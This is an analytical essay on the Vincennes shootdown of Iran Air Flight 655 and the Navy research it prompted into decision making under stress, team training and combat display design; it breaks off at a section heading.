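The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Captain Will Rogers was watching the boats and relied on others for the air picture. For operations in the Gulf, he had put his most trusted air-warfare officer at a console beside him to advise him and talk by radio to the task force commander. A less experienced officer took over as the ship's air-warfare coordinator. Two junior crew members also had important roles: the identification supervisor, and the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data over an internal voice circuit.

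Fogarty's team built the timeline below from the Aegis tapes, logs and testimony. Times are local and ranges are in nautical miles.

| Time | Recorded range and altitude | Events in the CIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after takeoff | The radar opens a track, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14, and another operator labels the track "F-14" on a large screen |
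| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's adviser reports an F-14 to the task force commander, and an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The aircraft reaches the range at which the ship had said it would fire, and Rogers waits |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The information coordinator starts calling out updates whenever the circuit is free, and soon reports a descent |
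| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

At 10:20 the forward gun jammed with a round in it. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, but Crist estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

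### How the airliner became an F-14

The supervisor had seen an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The only code Aegis recorded from Flight 655 was in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

Fogarty traced the error to a separate unit that showed the supervisor IFF replies from one chosen patch of airspace. When the supervisor selected the airliner just after takeoff, that patch lay over Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The airliner's symbol then moved toward the ship for almost 90 seconds, but the patch stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and its reply would have appeared beside the selected track. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so such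 a reply could have reached the ship. No one established which aircraft sent the reply.

The supervisor misread the situation, but the unit's design made it hard to get the correct reading. Fogarty recommended a mode in which the patch would follow the selected track.

The crew kept the label despite later evidence. The information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. The supervisor had looked at the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. When an officer suggested a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the suggestion had no further effect. The large screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide route as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the center.

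The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. In signal detection terms, a crew that relies on such experience will need little evidence to call a challenged aircraft hostile. But the challenges were a misleading sample, because more than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf every week and ships seldom had reason to challenge them.

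Crowe doubted that the F-14 label changed the outcome. He argued that without the label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

### Descending in the reports, climbing on the tapes

Flight 655 never descended before the missiles hit it. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. According to Crowe, the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Three other people in the CIC supported the coordinator, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

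The correct altitude was available throughout on each console, in a small text readout that listed about ten items for the selected track. The operators who broadcast the radio warnings gave altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in turn, all of which match the tapes. Even so, crew members reported that the aircraft was diving. The captain's adviser was the one officer placed to catch this error, but he passed it on to Rogers without checking the readout directly in front of him. He testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

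The displays made the error easier to miss. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show current altitude. The text readout gave a single figure, so an operator had to remember the previous one to know whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending", and asked for more work on separating crucial information from the rest. Both men still judged that Aegis had worked as designed. Crowe pointed out that no one had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. According to Fogarty, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

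To explain why the coordinator reported a descent, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He used the term "scenario fulfillment" to mean that the coordinator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously made the evidence fit. Crist found this explanation the most reasonable, because the coordinator's own readout would have shown a steady climb. The coordinator, who thought the ship's air-warfare coordinator was weak, had also begun to take the lead himself, and witnesses said he was yelling by the end.

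Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, which later accounts mention less often. The coordinator may have called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused the two on his readout. The numbers fit this quite well. The last altitude he reported correctly was 11,000 feet, and he then made reports at ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles. He later remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes show it at almost 13,000. This mix-up doesn't explain why two other people remembered a speed of about 450 knots when the tapes show about 380. An expectation of attack could explain that, and both may have happened.

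The two endorsers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the adviser for not checking it. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and he recommended against the censure. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci then told Crist to withdraw it.

### What the tapes leave open

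The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, and analysts could not recover what the captain, his adviser and the tactical action officer had called up on their consoles. The tapes show where the aircraft was and what some operators selected, but the timing and wording of the spoken reports are known only from memory.

Those memories may include details people learned afterwards. Several witnesses recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass through that altitude as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit, and Fogarty used this to explain one sailor's recollection. The ship's own report that day also gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots, so others could have picked up both figures before investigators interviewed them.

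Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, proposed instead that some of the crew had read another aircraft's data. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and Aegis merged the two records and kept 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers told Dotterway that he had asked what 4474 was doing, and that an operator had answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. An operator who typed in 4474 at that point would have seen the A-6's data.

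The tapes partly support this account. At 10:22 a fire-control operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to the speeds that witnesses remembered. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't address the reuse of 4474.

Other evidence counts against the theory that the silent change of track number caused the reports of a dive. The entry on the tapes gives only one altitude, which cannot show a descent, and the range should have looked wrong to anyone who read it. The A-6's track also dropped out of the ship's system 40 seconds later, probably before the information coordinator's first false report. Dotterway's statistics add little, because she removed the recollections that roughly agreed with the tapes, which showed the aircraft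 climbing, and then found a strong downward trend in the rest. Removing those recollections made such a trend very likely. The silent change was a weakness in the display, but the tapes do not show that it caused the false reports.

### Stress or organization

On October 6, 1988, five psychologists testified to a House of Representatives panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Roberts (1992) reports in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that they blamed predictable failures of judgment under "intense stress compounded by complex technology". She notes that they relied on Fogarty's report and its endorsements. Their testimony can therefore help show that his explanation is psychologically plausible, but it is not independent evidence of what happened in the CIC. Roberts, who had supervised Dotterway's thesis, thought people had begun to treat a speculation as a finding.

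Roberts also quotes a Navy medical team that called it "highly implausible" for five or more experienced people to misperceive their displays in the same way. The quotation comes from a book co-written by Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the question. Roberts identifies this team as the one that advised Fogarty, but by her dates its visit to the crew ended ten days after he signed his report, so the passage may come from a later assessment or a different team. The objection is also weaker if most of the five only heard the coordinator say that the aircraft was descending and did not misread anything themselves.

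Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, accepted that the crew was under stress but denied that this explained the disaster. Combat is always stressful, so a warship that can't identify aircraft under stress has failed as a weapon, even if all its equipment works. He criticized the Navy for concentrating on whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, rather than on the harder question of how it came to be so wrong.

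Rochlin's own answer distinguishes control from management. In control, people act on a model that they expect to cover every situation and correct any departure from it, while in management they accept that their model is incomplete and revise it as events unfold. He argued that the Vincennes crew had trained mainly for control and had little practice thinking up rival explanations for a track. On the aircraft carriers he had studied, the tactical action officer combined reports from many sources into one picture. On the Vincennes, he thought, that officer had become one more source of information for the captain, who decided whether to fire.

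Rochlin's main evidence was the Sides, a less advanced ship that tracked the same aircraft and did not treat it as a threat. The U.S. Department of Defense's published findings do not support his claim that the two ships were in the same circumstances. The Sides was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it. Its captain judged that the aircraft posed no threat to his ship because of the aircraft's path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar signals from the aircraft. He did not conclude that it was an airliner. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them. Correct information thus seems to have been lost on both ships, which supports Rochlin's concern with organization better than his claim that the simpler equipment led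 to a correct identification.

Ding (2024), who uses the Vincennes as one of four cases, examines the earlier choices that procurement officials and contractors made when they developed the software.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of ships with systems as complex as Aegis, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure human performance under overload. The psychologists asked Congress to pay for more research on decisions under stress. Congress agreed, and the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program.

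## How air-defense commanders decide and how teams were trained, 1990–1998

The Office of Naval Technology funded TADMUS, and two Navy laboratories ran it. The one in San Diego worked mainly on displays and a decision support system, and the one in Orlando worked on training. The program responded to two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark held fire on an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with missiles, and a year later the Vincennes fired on an airliner. In signal detection terms, changing the crews' criterion for firing could not have prevented both mistakes, so the Navy needed crews with better sensitivity, meaning they could better tell threats from non-threats.

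### A CIC made of desktop computers

*Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the program's laboratory, which its staff adapted from a trainer for antisubmarine crews. Six personal computers imitated the consoles of an Aegis cruiser's captain, tactical action officer, air-warfare coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor, who identifies foreign radar signals. A seventh ran the scenario and could move up to 150 ships and aircraft. Participants talked over simulated voice circuits, and staff played the task force commander and foreign pilots.

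The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf. Countries that began as friends had reasons to change sides, and several of them flew the same types of aircraft, so an aircraft's type was poor evidence of its allegiance. Aircraft approached the ship and ignored its warnings. Many scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away, as real encounters often do.

This realism made the crews hard to score. In ten pilot sessions, only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn to follow. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, thought this was very effective but saw no fair way to mark down the other teams for not doing it. They counted errors instead, and observers listed almost 150, including 33 cases of losing the overall picture and 21 of failing to act on something a teammate had said. In one scenario, people repeatedly used a neutral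 aircraft's track number for an aircraft they had declared hostile. Dotterway had suspected a similar confusion on the Vincennes.

The support staff varied so much in skill that the researchers later filled four of the six seats with Navy personnel who worked for the experiment. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports on six pairs of experienced officers who then served as captain and tactical action officer. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important tracks in each. The researchers counted an average of 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or political embarrassment, and the officers took only about half the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as doing nothing about an aircraft that had come close enough to fire. The researchers blamed limits of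 attention and memory. Only two errors were wrongful engagements, and in those the officers had skipped a step, such as a warning, before an attack that might otherwise have been justified.

### Deciding without comparing options

Older decision aids assumed that a good decision maker lists the options, chooses criteria, weights each criterion, rates every option and picks the one with the highest total. The psychologist Gary Klein (not the Klein of the vigilance review) doubted that experienced people work this way under pressure. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997) describes an Army-funded study in which he and his colleagues asked fire commanders about 156 decision points in more than 30 difficult incidents. The commanders had made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute. The researchers expected them to have compared at least a few options, but the commanders said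 they had compared none.

From these accounts Klein's group built the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps.

1. The commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type. With the type come the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, sensible goals and a usual response.
2. If the situation is unclear, or something violates the expectation, the commander builds a story that connects the evidence. When two explanations compete, the commander may build a story for each and judge which is more plausible.
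3. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular case. In simple cases people skip this step.
4. If the response seems workable, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and turns to the next most usual response only if the repair fails.

Suppose a tactical action officer sees an aircraft climbing along an airline route at the scheduled time. The officer recognizes it as an airliner, expects it to keep climbing, and takes no action except to check its altitude. If it instead turns toward the ship and descends, the expectation was wrong and the officer needs a new explanation.

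This process stops at the first workable response, which may not be the best one, but it is fast. It also lets a commander who imagines a plan going wrong improve the plan, whereas someone comparing fixed options can only choose among them. The process depends on experience, and Hutchins and colleagues accept that formal comparison may suit beginners who face an unfamiliar task.

### How Aegis officers described their decisions

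In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) set out to identify the decisions air-warfare officers make and the cues and strategies they use. Klein joined the group for a journal article, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996). The researchers interviewed officers about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions in their accounts. They coded each decision by whether it concerned what was happening or what to do about it, and by how the officer reached it.

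| Type of decision | Number | How officers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 103 | 87% by recognition, 13% by building a story |
| What to do | 80 | 95% by recognition, 5% by comparing options |

Officers compared options in about four of the 80 decisions about what to do. They meant only 20 of the 80 to end the incident. Another 24 were meant to put the ship in a better position, 22 to manage people or equipment, and 14 to get more information. The San Diego laboratory took these results as a reason to help officers understand the situation rather than rank their options.

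The study is good evidence that Aegis officers seldom weigh options formally, but its percentages are less reliable. An officer who briefly considered an alternative may not remember it in an interview. The model's definition of a decision also favors recognition, because Klein counts a decision wherever someone else could reasonably have acted differently, even if the commander never noticed a choice. Counting only the moments when officers felt they were choosing would probably raise the share of decisions in which they compared options. The 183 decisions came from just 14 incidents, so one unusual incident could shift the totals. The percentages also don't measure how often the officers were right.

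### The same evidence in a different order

Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick's work with Patriot officers is evidence against Klein's argument that the reasoning errors psychologists find in laboratories don't seem to occur outside them. They first published on the question in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992).

They were testing a theory by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues summarize in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. People start from what they currently believe and adjust it with each new report. The more firmly they believe something, the more a given piece of contrary evidence lowers that belief. A simple version, with belief *b* that a track is hostile and a weight *w* for each report, is:

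after a hostile sign: new *b* = *b* + *w*(1 − *b*)

after a friendly sign: new *b* = *b* − *wb*

Suppose an officer starts with a 50% belief that an aircraft is hostile, and *w* is 0.4. A hostile sign raises the belief to 70%, and a friendly sign then lowers it to 42%. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. An officer who treats anything above 50% as hostile would identify the same aircraft differently depending on which sign came last. If the two signs are equally strong, the correct answer is 50% in either order.

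*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports an experiment on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss. Under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on the research, Adelman added that officers' first impressions persisted if they could explain away the latest report, which otherwise had more influence. Two-person teams also showed these effects, so a partner at the next console was not a reliable safeguard.

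The officers were experienced and used the Army's own simulators, so the effect is hard to attribute to inexperience or artificial tasks. But the experimenters chose the sequences to bring out the effect, so the results can't show how often it happens in ordinary operations.

### Was recognition the problem on the Vincennes?

The Vincennes crew recognized a familiar kind of attack from a few cues and responded to it, much as the model describes. Hutchins and Duffy suggested that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, may have influenced the crew. If so, a model that treats recognition as expertise could encourage the habit that led to the disaster.

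Defenders of the model can answer that recognition is only its first step. Experts also check whether events match their expectations, and they revise or replace an explanation that no longer fits. Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993) cites the shoot-down as an example of an uninformative interface, which puts much of the blame on the displays. This is a fair defense of Captain Rogers, because the false reports of a descent would have confirmed the wrong explanation when he checked it.

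It is a weaker defense of the people whose own consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The other signs of an airliner also didn't lead the crew to build an alternative story. Adelman's results suggest why. Building a story helps an officer make sense of conflicting evidence, but it can also help the officer explain away the one report that should have changed the decision.

Defending the model this way also makes it impossible to refute, since good decisions count as recognition and bad ones as recognition without enough checking. To be useful to a navy, the model would have to predict when officers will stop and check.

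Naval officers may also learn less from experience than fire commanders, who soon see whether the fire is going out. When a suspicious aircraft flies away, a tactical action officer may never learn whether the pilot meant to attack. Years of such encounters could make an officer faster at recognizing threats but no more accurate.

### Training teams to coordinate

The most fully documented training trial tested whether teams could learn to coordinate while talking less. Asking for information and waiting for an answer takes too long under heavy load, so trainers taught team members to notice when a teammate was overloaded, offer help, and pass on information before anyone asked.

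Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analyzed results from 12 teams of five officers, half in Monterey and half in Newport. Four teams were controls, and four received the coordination training, with videos and two practice scenarios. The other four received the same training, and each team's tactical action officer also summarized the situation aloud every three minutes. Observers rated each team from 1 to 7 before and after.

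| Training | Performance, before and after | Teamwork, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56, 3.58 | 3.40, 3.53 |
| Coordination | 3.56, 4.28 | 3.54, 4.26 |
| Coordination and summaries | 4.69, 5.52 | 4.56, 5.42 |

After adjusting for starting scores, Green found that training produced statistically significant improvements in both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). The teams with summaries had the highest final scores, but they had started more than a point ahead. Their performance rose by 0.83 points, compared with 0.72 for teams given coordination training alone, so adding the summaries had little detectable benefit.

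The analysis also treated each team's two scores, one from a low-stress scenario and one from a high-stress scenario, as independent, which makes the p-values too small. Different observers rated the teams at the two sites. After the trial, control teams averaged 4.53 for performance in Monterey and 2.63 in Newport, a gap more than twice the average gain from training. Green recommended reviewing how the contractor chose and trained its observers.

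The Navy most wanted to know whether the training helped under stress. Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, reports that it did, and that teams improved most in high-stress conditions. Green's results don't support the claim that gains were largest under high stress. Teams with coordination training alone gained more in the low-stress scenarios, and teams with summaries gained about equally in low- and high-stress scenarios. Green found no significant overall effect of stress and did not test whether the benefit of training depended on stress.

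Green also warned that a leader's regular summaries could discourage disagreement. A subordinate might know a fact that contradicted the summary and keep quiet about it. Green wanted the same training to teach teams to speak up.

### Stress, debriefs and critical thinking

Stress exposure training taught sailors how stress affects performance, gave them ways to relax and refocus, and then gradually introduced stressors in simulated combat. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris say in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that experiments showed it improved performance, as did training in team leadership and critical thinking. But they give no group sizes or scores for these trials, so a reader can't judge how large the benefits were. The paper also describes a computer course that they were building from the same material.

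The Navy had stronger evidence on how to debrief teams after an exercise. A typical debrief goes through events in order, and team members take a limited part. In guided team self-correction, an instructor organizes the discussion around a model of good teamwork and helps the members find their own mistakes. *Guided Team Self-Correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches in Navy command and control teams. In the first study, with 25 teams, guided teams developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, with 13 teams, they worked together better and got better results. The guided debriefs differed from typical ones in both structure and participation, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the improvement.

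Critical-thinking training addressed the Vincennes problem most directly, because it taught officers to examine their own explanations of incomplete evidence. But officers who learn to question every assessment might lose confidence or react to every new detail. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested Army officers for both problems and found neither. Those officers were assessing a land battle, however, and an air-defense crew may have less than a minute to question its first explanation.

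## Displays, symbols and decision aids in the CIC, 1990–2005

Critical-thinking training taught officers to question their first explanation of a track. The consoles of the time made this hard because they showed where an aircraft was but not what it had been doing. The TADMUS laboratory in San Diego tried to solve this problem by changing the display.

### What officers had to remember

As on the Vincennes, an officer could tell whether an aircraft was descending only by remembering an earlier altitude and subtracting the current one. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of a track that falls from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in a minute. That is a rapid descent, but an officer who has checked three other tracks in the meantime may have forgotten the first altitude.

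Officers in the laboratory's baseline tests also had to remember what the ship had already done about each track, such as issuing a warning, and whether the pilot had answered, and they often got this wrong. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes officers who confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attached a completed action to the wrong track.

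Of the errors that Hutchins and colleagues attributed to losing the overall picture, 55% were wrong actions and 45% were omissions. Incorrect warnings were the largest group, at 29%. Most of these went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, or used the wrong level of urgency. In another case, an officer dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it was still close enough to launch a missile.

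Shipboard displays were also hard to change. Willey explains in *Shipboard Advanced Tactical Displays* that they ran on fixed electronic hardware, so they could support new missions only as far as the hardware's designers had anticipated them.

### The six modules

The laboratory built a prototype decision support system for the captain and the tactical action officer that ran on a personal computer alongside the existing displays. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, first showed experienced officers several versions of the proposed windows. One version plotted a track's altitude against its speed, with outlined regions for airliners, helicopters and fighters. Another used a grid of green, yellow and red cells. Rummel sorted the officers into analysts, "validaters" and reluctant users by how they would use the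 complete system.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) reports that the officers wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. The designers therefore preferred status displays, which show the system's information about a situation, to command displays, which tell the user what to do. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out the reasons before trusting the instruction.

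The prototype had six modules.

| Module | What it showed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current data in labeled, aligned columns, and the system's verdict of threat or non-threat | Misreading a figure or taking too long to find it |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past altitude and range, with both sides' weapon ranges | Forgetting earlier values and missing a climb or descent |
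| Response manager | The earliest and latest point for each planned action, and which actions the crew had taken | Leaving out a required action |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a verdict, and the assumptions it required | Clinging to a first explanation, or firing on a friendly aircraft |
| Comparison to normal values | Colored squares showing how well the track fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Judging a track on too few features |
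| Track priority list and alerts | Tracks in order of priority, with the next action and latest alert for each | Overlooking an important track |

The track history showed graphically what officers had previously had to calculate. On the Vincennes, it would have shown Flight 655's climb as a rising line. The response manager showed each action as a bar on a scale of distance from the ship, and a pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached. When the pointer reached the bar for jamming, for example, the officer could see that jamming was due and that the aircraft was close enough for it to work.

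The basis for assessment module was the designers' most direct answer to the Vincennes problem. To accept that a track was a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. The module listed that assumption, and the officer could then send a friendly aircraft to check it. The module also listed missing information, which is easy to overlook on a display that shows only what the sensors have found.

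### Eight crews with and without the system

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks and little time, for a total of 32 runs. Teams had only their usual displays in two scenarios and also had the prototype in the other two. The researchers varied the order across teams.

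Experts who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the prototype 66% of the time. The researchers also paused each scenario at set points to ask which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. By the end, teams did about equally well with or without it, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued warnings and pointed fire-control radar at tracks about as often with it as without it.

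The test can't show whether the early advantage came from better understanding or from following the prototype's list of tracks in priority order, because the researchers did not have the resources to test each module separately. The prototype's designers had worked closely with Navy experts, so the list would probably agree with what five other Navy experts thought, and a team could have scored well by reading from it.

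Teams with the prototype also talked less. The abstract reports significantly fewer communications "to clarify the tactical situation", but in the detailed results the significant drop was in exchanges of sensor data (t = 2.16, 15 degrees of freedom), and the share of messages coded as clarification did not differ. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 pairs of observations, but the study had only eight independent teams, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The abstract also states that the system lowered workload, although the paper reports no measurement of it.

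Less talk could help or harm a crew. On the Vincennes, false reports that the aircraft was descending spread by voice, and a captain with a graph of its altitude would have depended on them less. But when people speak less, their colleagues have fewer chances to hear a mistake and correct it. With the prototype, officers tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and their teams tended to query ambiguous orders more often, though the increase in queries was not statistically significant.

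The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They disliked the comparison to normal values and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. This fits poorly with the theory behind the system, because interviews had suggested that Aegis officers assess most situations by matching features, and the comparison did the matching for them. The track history also supported recognition, and officers valued it highly. They seem to have wanted a clear view of the aircraft's behavior more than a computer's assessment of what it resembled.

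### The second version

The second version, DSS-2, added a map and a row of buttons for the highest-priority tracks. It also put an arrow beside each altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after the Vincennes inquiry.

Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, asked participants to carry out basic tasks with DSS-2, such as finding a track by its number or judging whether an aircraft was close enough to fire. The targets were 90% successful completion and average ratings of at least "somewhat easy" and "somewhat satisfied". DSS-2 missed the first two targets and met the third. Every participant enjoyed using it and thought it would be a significant step forward, but given the missed targets, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they could operate it. Longer training might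 have improved the results, but a crew under attack has no time to work out how the controls function.

The program's last experiment was to combine the decision support system with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith described the plan in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* in 1999, when four teams had finished. Eight six-person teams would use ordinary simulated displays, and eight others would receive both the system and training in decision making and teamwork. Equipment would track the tactical action officer's eyes and pupils to estimate mental effort. After each practice scenario, the trained teams would replay events on the system and discuss them.

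In the Persian Gulf, an aircraft could come close enough to fire at a ship while still in its own country's airspace, but the rules of engagement did not allow the ship's crew to warn it until it had left that airspace. The response manager could display this conflict, but the captain still had to decide what to do.

The experiment could test whether the whole package worked, but not how much the display contributed. The trained teams would also spend two days on the exercise, while the others would spend only one. Five teams had used the system without training in 1998, but that was a pilot to refine the procedure.

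### How a symbol shows identity

A CIC crew watches a map made up mostly of small symbols. In the Naval Tactical Data System's set, a circle means friendly, a diamond hostile and a square unknown. A whole shape stands for a ship, the top half for an aircraft and the bottom half for a submarine, so an operator can read both identity and type from one outline. A line extending from the symbol shows the track's course, and a longer line means a faster track.

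The later American standard, MIL-STD-2525, and its NATO counterpart, APP-6, add color. Blue means friendly, red hostile, green neutral and yellow unknown. The frame's shape also shows the identity, which helps on a poor screen or when an operator is color-blind. A smaller mark inside the frame can show the type of aircraft or ship.

Symbols for uncertain identities, such as "suspect" and "assumed friend", are difficult to design. They have to resemble the symbol for the firm identity closely enough to make sense, yet differ enough that a busy operator doesn't mistake a tentative identification for an established one. *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols* (2011) reports an Australian defense laboratory's tests of the air symbols. A proposed change to the "suspect" symbol appeared to work, but the "assumed friend" symbol still needed changes before people could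 detect both it and the ordinary "friend" symbol well enough.

### Realistic icons and perspective views

In the 1990s Navy researchers also developed more realistic displays. A prototype for air-defense commanders showed the battle in a perspective view, with aircraft drawn as miniature models. Its supporters hoped officers would understand such a scene at a glance.

Small, realistic aircraft icons look alike, and people named standard symbols faster when Harvey Smallman, Mark St. John and their colleagues showed them both kinds one at a time. Iran's F-14s were American-built, so an accurate picture of one could represent either a friend or an enemy. A realistic icon can also make a doubtful classification look certain. Someone on the Vincennes labeled an airliner "F-14" on a large screen, and a picture of a fighter in place of that label would probably not have led the crew to question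 it.

Perspective causes a different problem, because each point on a flat screen can stand for many positions in space. Suppose the viewpoint looks down at 45 degrees from behind the ship. An aircraft 10 nautical miles ahead at about 12,000 feet (two nautical miles) then appears at almost the same height on the screen as one 12 miles ahead at sea level. An officer could confuse a high aircraft with a more distant low one. A flat map shows position exactly but leaves out altitude, which a separate side view can supply. DSS-2 paired the two views, and Morrison and colleagues kept a three-dimensional view only as an option for judging general spatial relations.

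In *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, Smallman, St. John and Cowen examined when perspective views are worth using. The group's experiments suggested that perspective views help people understand the shape of an object or terrain, while flat views are better for judging relative positions, which air defense depends on heavily.

A realistic perspective display differs from a flat symbolic one in both its view and the way it depicts aircraft. *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects. Three groups of 13 people watched the same nine-minute naval air-defense scenario, one in perspective with icons, one on a flat map with icons and one on a flat map with symbols. Every 30 seconds the experimenters stopped the scenario and asked what people remembered about the aircraft. Comparing the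 first two groups would show the effect of the view, and comparing the last two would show the effect of using symbols instead of icons.

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, tried to explain why users and designers still prefer highly realistic displays even though these displays perform poorly. They blamed a misplaced faith that realistic displays are intuitive. People also tend to overestimate how much they notice in a scene, so they see little need for a display that points out changes. A navy that chose its displays by asking officers what they liked could therefore choose poor ones.

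### The cues behind a threat rating

Officers and computers that rank tracks both need rules for what makes a track threatening. Hutchins and colleagues estimated that an officer with complete data would use about 12 variables, none of them decisive. For example, officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. The pilot of a low aircraft may slow down to aim better, or for an innocent reason. The aircraft's response to a warning is also evidence, but a pilot who doesn't answer may have no suitable radio.

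Michael Liebhaber and Bela Feher, who also worked with the Navy in San Diego, later studied how air-defense officers combine cues such as an aircraft's origin, IFF reply, radar signals, altitude, speed, course and distance from an airline route. In their model, an officer picks a profile of what a particular kind of aircraft should do, then raises or lowers the threat rating when the track departs from it.

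The meaning of a cue can change with the profile that an officer or a computer compares it with. Rogers, who had been told that the aircraft was an F-14, was suspicious of Flight 655's distance from the center of its airline route. An officer who started with the profile of an airliner would have found that distance normal.

### When the display ranks the threats

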